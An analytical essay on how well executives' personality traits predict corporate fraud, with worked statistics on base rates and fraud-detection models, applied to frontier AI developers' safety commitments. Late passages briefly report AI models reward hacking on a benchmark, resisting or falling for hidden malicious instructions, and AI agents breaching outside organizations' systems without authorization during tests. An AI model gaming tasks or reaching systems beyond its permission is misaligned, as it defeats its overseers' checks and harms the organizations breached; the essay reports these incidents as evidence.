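The leader's character can matter alongside the rival explanations. A bold chief executive may be dangerous only when the board is inattentive, and there is some evidence for this. Banerjee and colleagues found that overconfident leaders added to the risk of a lawsuit only at companies that lacked the independent oversight Sarbanes-Oxley later required. Yost and Yu found that tax-aggressive executives had much smaller effects where large institutions held more of the shares. Chircop and colleagues found that the link between risk-taking pay and violations was weaker when directors were less busy, and so presumably had more time to watch. That last result concerns pay rather than personality, and they mention it without publishing the figures.

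Here is what such an interaction would do to the statistics, with invented yearly chances of a violation:

| | Cautious leader | Bold leader |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | 5% | 5% |
| Weak oversight | 6% | 12% |

Suppose a chief executive's boldness makes no difference to the risk of violations at companies with strong oversight but doubles it at companies with weak oversight. If four companies in five have strong oversight, violations average 5.2% under cautious leaders and 6.4% under bold ones, so boldness seems to raise the risk by about a quarter. If four in five have weak oversight, the averages are 5.8% and 10.6%, and boldness seems to raise the risk by more than 80%. Both calculations are correct, but neither figure describes any actual company. Someone who knows only that a leader is bold should find out how strong the company's oversight is before estimating the risk.

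The effects of a chief executive and of weak oversight are hard to separate, because leaders change the oversight they work under. Elizabeth Holmes dismissed the finance chief who questioned her company's demonstrations, and Davidson and colleagues found that board monitoring weakened during the tenures of free-spending chief executives. A researcher who adjusts for weak oversight may therefore remove part of the leader's own effect, while one who doesn't may blame the leader for a board that was already weak. Measuring oversight before the leader arrives solves this for hired chief executives, but not for founders, who were there before the board.

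## How well could a trait predict what one company will do?

In the last section's invented table, a company with a bold leader and weak oversight had a 12% chance of a violation each year, twice that of a company with a cautious leader. Yet 88 of every 100 companies with bold leaders and weak oversight would have no violation that year. A study of thousands of companies can show that a trait matters on average and still be of very little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

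### Significant but weak

If a trait correlates at 0.1 with how often companies break rules, it accounts for 1% of the variation (the correlation squared). In a sample of 2,000 companies, the t-statistic would be about 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96, so researchers could be confident that the relationship isn't zero.

Using the trait would hardly improve forecasts for individual companies, though. It would reduce the typical error by about half a percent. If two companies were picked at random, the one with the higher-scoring leader would have the worse record about 53% of the time.

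A larger sample raises the t-statistic without making the relationship any stronger. With 100,000 observations, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, although it would account for only a ten-thousandth of the variation.

### From a warning sign to a forecast

For a yes-or-no event such as fraud, Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn a warning sign into a forecast:

odds of fraud given the sign = odds before × (share of fraud companies with the sign ÷ share of other companies with it)

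Davidson and colleagues found that 20% of chief executives at fraud companies had a legal record, compared with 5% at similar companies, so a record multiplies the odds of fraud by four. If 3% of companies commit fraud, a record raises the odds from 3 to 97 to 12 to 97, a probability of about 11%.

In 1,000 companies with that base rate, 30 commit fraud, and six of those have a chief executive with a record. About 48 of the 970 honest companies also have one. An investor who avoided all 54 would be wrong about roughly eight in nine of them, and would still own shares in 24 of the 30 frauds. A clean record lowers the probability of fraud only from 3% to 2.5%.

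The answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of companies committing fraud | If the chief executive has a record | If not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 14% | 39% | 12% |

All four rates are realistic for some purpose. The first comes from Walker (2021), who calculates in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cover about 0.7% of yearly observations of US companies. The next two come from Dyck and colleagues' estimate that 10% of large listed companies are committing fraud and that a third of it comes to light. The last is the rate of recorded fraud among Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022 in *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?*, though a ratio from American data may not apply to Chinese companies.

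Ignoring the base rate of fraud can make a prediction badly wrong. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, about 80% of the chief executives with records led fraud companies, but half the companies in the sample were frauds by design.

The ratio of four is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues matched the comparison companies on broad industry and estimated probability of fraud, based on factors such as size, debt and share returns, so records may be more or less common among chief executives of honest companies in general. The 5% comes from so few people that its margin of error runs from about 2% to 11%. With a 3% base rate, that range alone puts the probability of fraud at a company whose chief executive has a record anywhere from about 5% to more than 20%. Most of the offenses were traffic violations.

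Other signs are weaker. In the same draft, 37% of chief executives at fraud companies owned luxury goods, compared with 30% at the others, so learning that a chief executive owns them would raise a 3% probability of fraud to 3.7%.

Combining signs helps if they are separate pieces of evidence. Davidson and colleagues found no significant correlation between legal records and overconfidence. Schrand and Zechman's option measure classified 67% of their enforcement group as overconfident, against 45% of the comparison group, so that sign multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If a chief executive had both a legal record and this sign of overconfidence, a 3% probability of fraud would rise to about 16%, but only about 13% of fraud companies would have such a leader. Requiring more signs makes the warning more reliable but misses more fraud companies.

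### Testing forecasts on unseen companies

These calculations assume that the association will be as strong in new companies as in the ones where researchers found it. It is usually weaker, so a fairer test is to fit a model to some companies and check its forecasts on others.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of such forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fraud company a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, a chief executive's legal record alone would have an AUC of 0.575, because in most pairs both chief executives would have clean records and the record couldn't tell them apart.

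CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020) describes a model by the accounting researcher Yang Bao and four colleagues. It uses 28 figures from a company's accounts, such as total assets and unpaid bills, and combines the predictions of many simpler models. Because frauds are rare, it trains on samples that leave out many of the honest companies. Bao and colleagues fitted the model to earlier years and tested it on 2003 to 2008, where it scored 0.725, compared with 0.672 for an older model that used 14 financial ratios.

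Regulators can't investigate every company, so the researchers also checked the 1% that the model rated riskiest each year, about 60 companies. Over six years, 16 of the model's warnings, or about 4.5%, correctly identified a fraud.

Even that was too high. When a fraud lasted for years, the model could learn from the early years that the company was committing fraud, and its warnings about the later years would still count as correct predictions. The researchers had tried to prevent this, but Walker found that their safeguard missed 17 of their 413 cases, which had two different labels because of a gap in the data. One was the car-parts maker Delphi, whose case covered 2000 to 2004. The model learned from the earlier years and then flagged the later ones, although the SEC did not act until 2006. These 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 correct warnings. When Walker restored the original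 labels, only nine warnings were correct, or 2.5%, slightly below the older model's 2.63%.

Bao, Ke and colleagues replied in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* that the criticism did not change their conclusions, but they published a correction in 2022. According to *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022), the corrected model still scores 0.723 overall, but finds 10 frauds among the 1% of companies it ranks riskiest, compared with eight for the older model. Picking the same number of companies at random would have found two or three at the average fraud rate. Either model would therefore help a regulator decide where to look first, although well over 90% of its warnings would be wrong.

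### What executives say

Company accounts contain little information about the person in charge. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) studied executives more directly in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, by analyzing how they talk. They collected transcripts of US companies' quarterly earnings calls from September 2003 to May 2007, and labeled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to that quarter's accounts. They used four definitions of "serious", the strictest requiring an SEC enforcement release. Their model used 19 features of an executive's language, such as the length of the remarks and the number of extremely positive words. They fitted it to nine tenths of the calls, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

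The AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 for chief executives and from 0.58 to 0.67 for finance chiefs, depending on the definition. Both were highest under the strictest definition. When the researchers flagged the most suspicious-looking tenth of chief executives' calls, they caught about a quarter of the deceptive ones. But only 3.9% of the flagged calls were deceptive, compared with 1.6% of all calls.

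Some individual features look much more impressive, but an odds ratio can sound large because it describes a difference that rarely occurs. Under the strictest definition, a chief executive who used 29 more extremely positive words in a typical call had 3.5 times the odds of deception. The average was only 21 such words, so few chief executives differ by that much.

The true accuracy may be even lower, because the researchers split the calls at random. One executive's calls from neighboring quarters of the same misstatement could be in both the fitting and the testing data, as with Delphi.

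The share of calls that a model classifies correctly is a poor measure of success, because a model that labels every call truthful can score well without detecting any deception. Discussing an earlier version of the study, Language Log's *Linguistic Deception Detection* points out that the model classified 64% of calls by chief executives of financial companies correctly, while labeling every call truthful would have been correct about 90% of the time.

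### The price of false alarms

In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven fraud models by weighing the benefit of each correct warning against the cost of the wrong ones. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught, and all seven were too costly for auditors to use. Suppose that missing a fraud costs an auditor $20 million and dropping an honest client costs $1 million. A hundred false alarms would then cost $100 million, five times what the one correct warning saves. False alarms cost investors less because they can usually buy a different share, and two of the models gave investors a net benefit.

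One of those two was the M-Score, which Beneish devised in the 1990s. Newer models nearly doubled its success rate but raised many more false alarms, according to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. Beneish has an interest in that conclusion, but false alarms are a problem for all warnings about rare events.

A false alarm about a person can do more harm than one about a set of accounts. An auditor can check a suspicious sales figure against the bank statements, but a chief executive flagged for a personality trait has no comparable way to prove the warning wrong.

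### Does knowing the leader improve the forecast?

An outsider most needs to know whether a trait adds anything to what the accounts already show. Researchers could test this by fitting one model to company data alone and another to the same data plus the trait, then comparing them on companies that neither had seen. Bao and colleagues call executives' personal behavior a useful predictor of fraud, but they left it out because they wanted data that anyone could get cheaply for every listed company. Larcker and Zakolyukina found that their language-based model did at least as well as several accounting models, but that doesn't show how much better the two kinds of information would do together.

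Among the trait studies, Davidson and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they compared companies with similar estimated risks of fraud. Their result suggests that an executive's legal record adds information, but they measured the association within their own sample. Most of the other trait studies also report how strong an association is without testing how well it identifies rule-breakers among new companies. These studies therefore don't show whether adding a measure of narcissism or overconfidence would improve a model like Bao and colleagues'. I expect a small gain at best, because a measured trait adds noise as well as information.

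### When the setting changes

A trait can predict fraud without causing it, for example if companies with weak boards both commit more fraud and hire bolder leaders. If a new law then gave every company a strong board, the bold leaders would still be there, but their boldness would no longer predict fraud. Someone who knew only the correlation would have no reason to expect this change. The link between overconfidence and shareholder lawsuits similarly faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms.

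The machine-learning model also did worse as time passed. In the published version, 13.3% of its warnings for 2003 were correct, but only 3.4% of those for 2005 and none for 2008. With the corrected labels, that share started lower and declined similarly. The relationship between accounts and fraud may have changed, or there may have been fewer enforcement cases to find.

Bao and colleagues ended their test in 2008 because the SEC reduced its enforcement against accounting fraud from about 2009. Gow points out that the model predicts SEC enforcement rather than fraud, so nobody could use it to forecast later years. A trait model trained on enforcement records would have the same weakness, because it would partly be predicting the regulator's behavior.

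Larcker and Zakolyukina likewise warn that their results may not apply to other years, because the conference calls they studied took place while companies were adjusting to Sarbanes-Oxley. Testing on unseen companies from the same years can't detect this problem. A critic who is apparently Beneish, in remarks on a University of Toronto Mississauga site, complains that two leading fraud models had no credible record of forecasting after publication. Such forecasting is a much harder test than predicting data the researchers had set aside.

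### When every leader scores high

A trait may also be little help in comparing companies whose leaders have similar scores. Suppose the yearly chance of a violation rises steadily with a leader's boldness, from 5% at a score of 0 to 15% at a score of 100. Among leaders who score between 20 and 80, the chance ranges from 7% to 13%. Among leaders who score between 75 and 85, it ranges only from 12.5% to 13.5%. Each point of boldness has the same effect in the second group, and boldness explains why that group is riskier than average, but it is almost no help in predicting which of the group's companies are more likely to commit a violation.

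Statisticians call this restricted range, and it shrinks correlations:

correlation in the narrow group = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all leaders, and u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread among all leaders. If r is 0.3 and the narrow group has half the usual spread, the correlation falls to about 0.16, and the share of the variation that the trait explains falls from 9% to 2.4%. The formula assumes that risk rises at the same rate across the range of scores.

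Measurement error makes the problem worse. If leaders' true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, and the measuring method adds an error of about 10 points, half the variation in the measured scores reflects real differences. If the true scores typically differ from the average by only 3 points and the error stays the same, real differences make up about 8% of the variation. A ranking of such leaders from interviews or press photographs would be mostly noise.

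Chief executives of large companies have passed through many rounds of selection, so they probably vary somewhat less in their traits than other people do. The experiments on narcissism used students and members of the public, so their correlations may overstate how well narcissism distinguishes one chief executive from another.

Restricted range does less harm if a trait matters only at the extreme. In the study of narcissism and accruals, for example, only the highest-scoring tenth of chief executives stood out. If that pattern is real, a group of high scorers could include some above the danger threshold and some below it. A forecaster would then have to know where the threshold is and measure each leader precisely enough to tell which side they are on. Current measures of narcissism aren't precise enough for that.

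## What does this research support saying about frontier AI developers?

The heads of frontier AI developers, of whom there are perhaps half a dozen, probably differ little in boldness, since few timid people set out to build the most powerful technology they can. Outsiders mostly want to know whether these companies will keep their safety commitments, which none of the studies of executives' traits measured. There is still a decent argument for using the research, but it is limited by what the studies measured, which companies they covered and how few AI developers there are.

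### Why the findings might carry over

Leaders should matter most where they have the most discretion, and the evidence on profit and conduct ratings mildly supports this. AI development has several features that widen discretion. The market is growing quickly. For example, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Products change constantly, and no US federal law specifies how safe a model must be before a company can release it.

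Safety commitments leave even more room for discretion, because the company writes them, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers signed a voluntary, 308-word safety accord at the White House. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quotes David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the accord "does give a lot of freedom to the companies".

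The big decisions also seem to rest with a few people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The experts also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. The release of a model may depend on a single meeting, so the character of whoever runs that meeting could matter more than a leader's character does for a company's accident record, which depends on thousands of employees at hundreds of sites.

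Founders also run or control most of these companies. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each founded or co-founded the developer they lead, and Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of its votes. Dyck, Fang and colleagues linked founder control to more fraud at start-ups. So if the research applies to any companies outside its samples, these seem likely to be among them.

### How free the leaders are

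The leaders may have less freedom than this suggests. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal. But it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A company with bills like these can't easily stop releasing models for half a year, whoever runs it. In the theory, large sunk investments narrow leaders' discretion, although here the leaders chose to sign the contracts.

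Governments also limit what developers can do. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, days after its release. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the White House's "SI Force" (SI stands for Super Intelligence) gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If one passes, leaders' traits should matter less than they do now.

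For now, a chief executive probably has wide discretion over what to promise and much less over whether to keep a promise that turns out to be expensive. If so, the executive's personality may influence which commitments a company makes more than whether it keeps them once they become expensive.

### How a broken promise differs from fraud

A broken safety commitment often involves no material lie or breach of the law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks that developers publish rely heavily on if-then commitments, which take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A developer might promise, for example, to hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has better safeguards. If none of its models can do that yet, the company has kept its promise without having to hold anything back, so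 its record doesn't show what it will do later.

Some of these conditions are now met or nearly met. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. So the next few years should be much more informative than the last few.

Even when the condition has been met, it can be hard to tell whether the company kept its word. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 35% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers concluded that the frameworks' vague wording makes it difficult to predict what a company will do or determine whether it has kept its commitments.

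Another difference is that executives who falsify accounts have to hide it, and much of the research on traits is about people willing to do that. A developer can drop a commitment openly by publishing a new version of its policy. We don't know whether the same traits predict both. A leader who craves admiration might break a promise quietly to avoid a public retreat, in which case narcissism would be associated with fewer revised commitments and more hidden breaches.

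A profit forecast that turns out too high may be the closest thing to a broken promise that researchers have measured, because it is a voluntary public statement about the future that anyone can check later. Lee and colleagues found that founders publish more of these overly high forecasts than hired chief executives do, which mildly supports the idea that founders also make overly optimistic safety promises. The comparison is limited because companies often miss forecasts through bad luck, but they choose to drop safety commitments.

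### Who has kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether developers do what they promise. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments, which included testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each about a step a company could take. A company got a point for each step that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had taken.

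OpenAI got 25 points out of 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Amazon and Meta got 20 each, and Apple came last with four. Two of the researchers scored every question independently and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company, before the whole team settled them. Since the top four are only one point apart from each other in sequence, a different team could easily have put them in another order. The gap between the top six companies, which averaged 74%, and the other ten, which averaged 41%, is much more reliable.

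The study also doesn't count broken promises. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps in the right direction even when their other conduct went in the opposite direction. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies got no credit for steps they had taken but published nothing about.

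The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, uses a broader measure. Its reviewers graded each company on evidence up to June 3, 2026 in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored below 1. The reviewers compared companies with an ideal standard, not with their own promises, so a company could get a bad grade without breaking a promise.

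The companies' ranking changes from area to area. In current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C−, ahead of Meta's D−, but in risk assessment they both failed and Meta got a D+. The overall ranking is a simple average of the six areas, so someone who cared mostly about one area would rank the companies differently. The reviewers had to assume that what companies reported was true. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the Index doesn't suit the way it develops its models, which users can download and modify.

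Another approach is to test the models themselves. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A company's ranking depends on the benchmark and on which of its models are tested.

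| Scoring | What it grades | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of steps toward the White House commitments | OpenAI | Apple |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic | Cohere |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' view of safety practice in six areas | Anthropic | Mistral |
| Gray Swan's tracker | How models behave on 17 benchmarks | Varies by benchmark | Varies by benchmark |

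Each of these four is useful for some purpose, but none supplies what a study of leaders and broken promises would need: a list of commitments, the date each one came due, and an outside judgment of whether the company kept it.

### Unusual companies

Most of the research covers large listed companies that any shareholder majority can control. Until 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, and chief executives seem to matter somewhat more at private companies, at least for profit in Sweden. Two have since gone public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November with the largest share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

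A stock market listing makes these developers more like the companies in the samples, because they then publish accounts and face a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic is still very unusual in that its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, and public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the co-founders. This structure might restrain the founders better than an ordinary board would, or it might protect them from investors who want a change. The research can't settle which, because it covers hardly any companies like this.

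It can also be unclear whose traits to measure. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and runs it, but Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a hired manager. Alphabet's founders still hold most of its votes. A researcher studying Google DeepMind's safety record could reasonably measure any of these people's traits, and the findings could depend on the choice.

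The better research designs depend on companies changing leaders, which frontier AI developers seldom do. Anthropic, xAI and Meta have each had one chief executive from the start. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him five days later, too soon to learn anything about the company's conduct without him. Researchers therefore can't separate the leader's effect from the company's.

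### Nobody has measured the traits

There seem to be no published, validated personality scores for the people who run frontier AI developers. Journalists have written a great deal about these people's characters, but profiles aren't measurements, and journalists already know how the companies have behaved, which may influence how they describe the executives. AI researchers do publish personality scores for language models. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests models for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but its results aren't evidence about the executives.

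Most of the usual proxy measures would work badly for the chief executives of frontier AI developers. Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism index compares the chief executive's pay with that of the next-best-paid executive. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, so the cash part of the index would rank him among the least narcissistic chief executives in America. The option measure of overconfidence needs a record of when executives could have exercised their options, which a founder whose wealth is in ordinary shares may not have. Private companies don't file the notarized documents from which Ham and colleagues measured signatures.

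Trained raters could watch interviews instead, but it would be hard to find any with no opinion of Musk or Altman, so their scores would partly reflect the companies' reputations.

### What six companies can show

Suppose that someone obtained good trait scores for six developers anyway, ranked the leaders from least to most narcissistic, and ranked the companies by how well they kept their commitments. The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

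rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

With six companies, the correlation between the trait ranking and the conduct ranking has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, all equally likely if the trait is unrelated to conduct. Twelve of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.886: the one that matches the trait ranking, five that swap one pair of neighbors, and six that swap two separate pairs of neighbors. Another 12 give an equally strong negative correlation, so chance alone produces a result this strong 24 times in 720, or 3.3% of the time. The next possible value, 0.829, misses the threshold because chance produces a correlation at least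 that strong 5.8% of the time.

In a study of six companies, only a correlation of 0.89 or more would be statistically significant, and no real link between a trait and corporate conduct is likely to be nearly that strong. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would be high for this field, such a study would produce a significant result less than one time in ten. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 85 companies, more than the number of frontier AI developers, and a true correlation of 0.1 would require about 780. A significant result from six companies would also overstate the strength of the link.

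The White House study and the AI Safety Index have only four developers in common (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), too few to test whether their rankings are related. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 8.3% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Collecting more data on the same companies doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues' 30 questions give 180 answers for six companies, but there are still only six leaders. Following the six companies for ten years has the same problem. A researcher who compared five traits with four different scorings would also have about an even chance of getting at least one significant result by luck, if the 20 comparisons were independent.

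### The same leader, a different promise

Evidence from a few companies can still show that a simple explanation is wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its main safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had given up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Dario Amodei was chief executive when Anthropic made the pledge and when it dropped it, so his personality alone can't explain both decisions.

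Personality might still be part of the explanation. An optimist may have made the pledge expecting safeguards to keep up with the models, or rivals to make the same promise, and dropped it when neither happened. A cynic might have made it for the publicity and dropped it at the same moment. Outsiders who see only the pledge and its removal can't distinguish these two from each other, or from a cautious person who concluded that pausing alone would let someone less careful take the lead.

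The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety commitments eroding before governments have put anything durable in their place. Because four companies with quite different leaders moved in the same direction, competition is a better explanation than any one leader's character. A trait shared by all four leaders could also explain why they gave way, but not why they kept their pledges until then.

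Scores can also change a lot under the same leader. In the previous edition of the Index, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, with Musk and Zuckerberg still in charge, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Some of the change is real, since Meta published a more detailed safety framework. Some of it probably comes from the method, because the new edition had two more indicators, another reviewer and one more company. One of the indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and xAI didn't answer this time.

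Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as saying, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over building and releasing its models to be confident of their safety, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This promise is stronger than his policy from February of the same year. Such promises are hard to check, because this one relies on the company's own confidence and names no threshold or outside judge.

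None of this proves that leaders are irrelevant. A different chief executive at Anthropic might never have made the original pledge, or might have kept it, but there is no otherwise identical company with a different leader to test this against.

### Different leaders, similar incidents

In 2026, models from several developers got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers similar breaches by Anthropic's models. Models from Google and Meta reportedly also reached outside systems without authorization.

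These companies have very different leaders, and differences between leaders can't explain incidents that happened at all of them. More likely causes are that the models had become capable enough to break out and that the companies were running similar tests without good enough barriers. The leaders' characters might help explain why one company had more or worse incidents than another, but nobody has comparable counts, because the companies run different tests and decide for themselves what to disclose. A company that tests its models hard and reports everything will look worse than one that does neither.

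An incident is also different from a broken commitment. A model can escape from a test at a company that kept all its promises, because the promised measures weren't good enough. That is evidence about the company's competence or the difficulty of the problem. If a company quietly skips a safety report it promised to publish, that is evidence about whether it keeps its word, even if no harm results. Comparing leaders' personalities with a single "safety record" that combines the two would mix outcomes that may have different causes.

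The company's response to an incident is better evidence of its reliability. It may already have promised to notify the authorities, publish an account or stop a certain kind of test. For at least some of these promises, outsiders can check whether the company kept them.

### What an outsider can use

The research supports only slightly adjusting an estimate about a developer before seeing evidence about that company. Of the five developers in the Index with full published safety frameworks, four have weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. That suggests a rough starting estimate of 80% that another developer would weaken or drop a similar pledge. Overconfidence and tax-aggressiveness were each associated with about a third more risk of lawsuits or violations. If a well-measured trait raised the odds of weakening or dropping a pledge by a third, the estimate would rise from 80% to 84%. If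 there is only an even chance that the findings apply to AI companies, it would rise to about 82%. That two-point increase is far smaller than the uncertainty in a starting estimate based on five companies.

Chief executives' traits seem to matter less under strong oversight, so outsiders can learn more by asking who can stop the chief executive. For an AI developer, the useful questions are whether anyone below or beside the chief executive can block a release, whether that person has ever done so, and who could dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, it matters a great deal who chooses the trust's members and whether the co-founders could change its powers.

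In *AI #197*, a post on a weekly AI blog, thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company. Whether these evaluators restrain anyone depends on who picks them, what they can see and whether they can publish bad news. Enron had an outside auditor, which it paid, and still committed accounting fraud.

Employees found the problems first at Uber and Theranos, so it matters whether staff at AI developers can speak up safely. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued when he resigned that outsiders should pay attention to companies' cultures as well as to specific rules. These people left on bad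 terms or in protest, so their accounts may be one-sided. But Kutter and Weiß found that finance chiefs matter more than chief executives for false financial accounts, and the person who writes the safety reports is arguably in a similar position. Outsiders should probably notice who holds that job and why the last person left it.

How well leaders have kept their earlier safety promises is a better guide to them than their driving records or their manner in interviews. The relevant questions are whether the company did what it said by the date it gave and, if it couldn't, whether it said so before the deadline or someone else found out afterwards, and whether it explained what had changed. Anthropic's February revision is evidence against the durability of its pledges, but it also shows openness about dropping them, and a fair record would include both. The same questions apply to Altman,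 Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg.

The research does not support ranking AI developers by their leaders' personalities. Nobody has measured those personalities properly, the leaders probably differ less from one another than from other people, and there are too few of them to test whether the ranking predicts anything. A ranking would also do harm, because a company whose chief executive seems modest and thoughtful would get less scrutiny.
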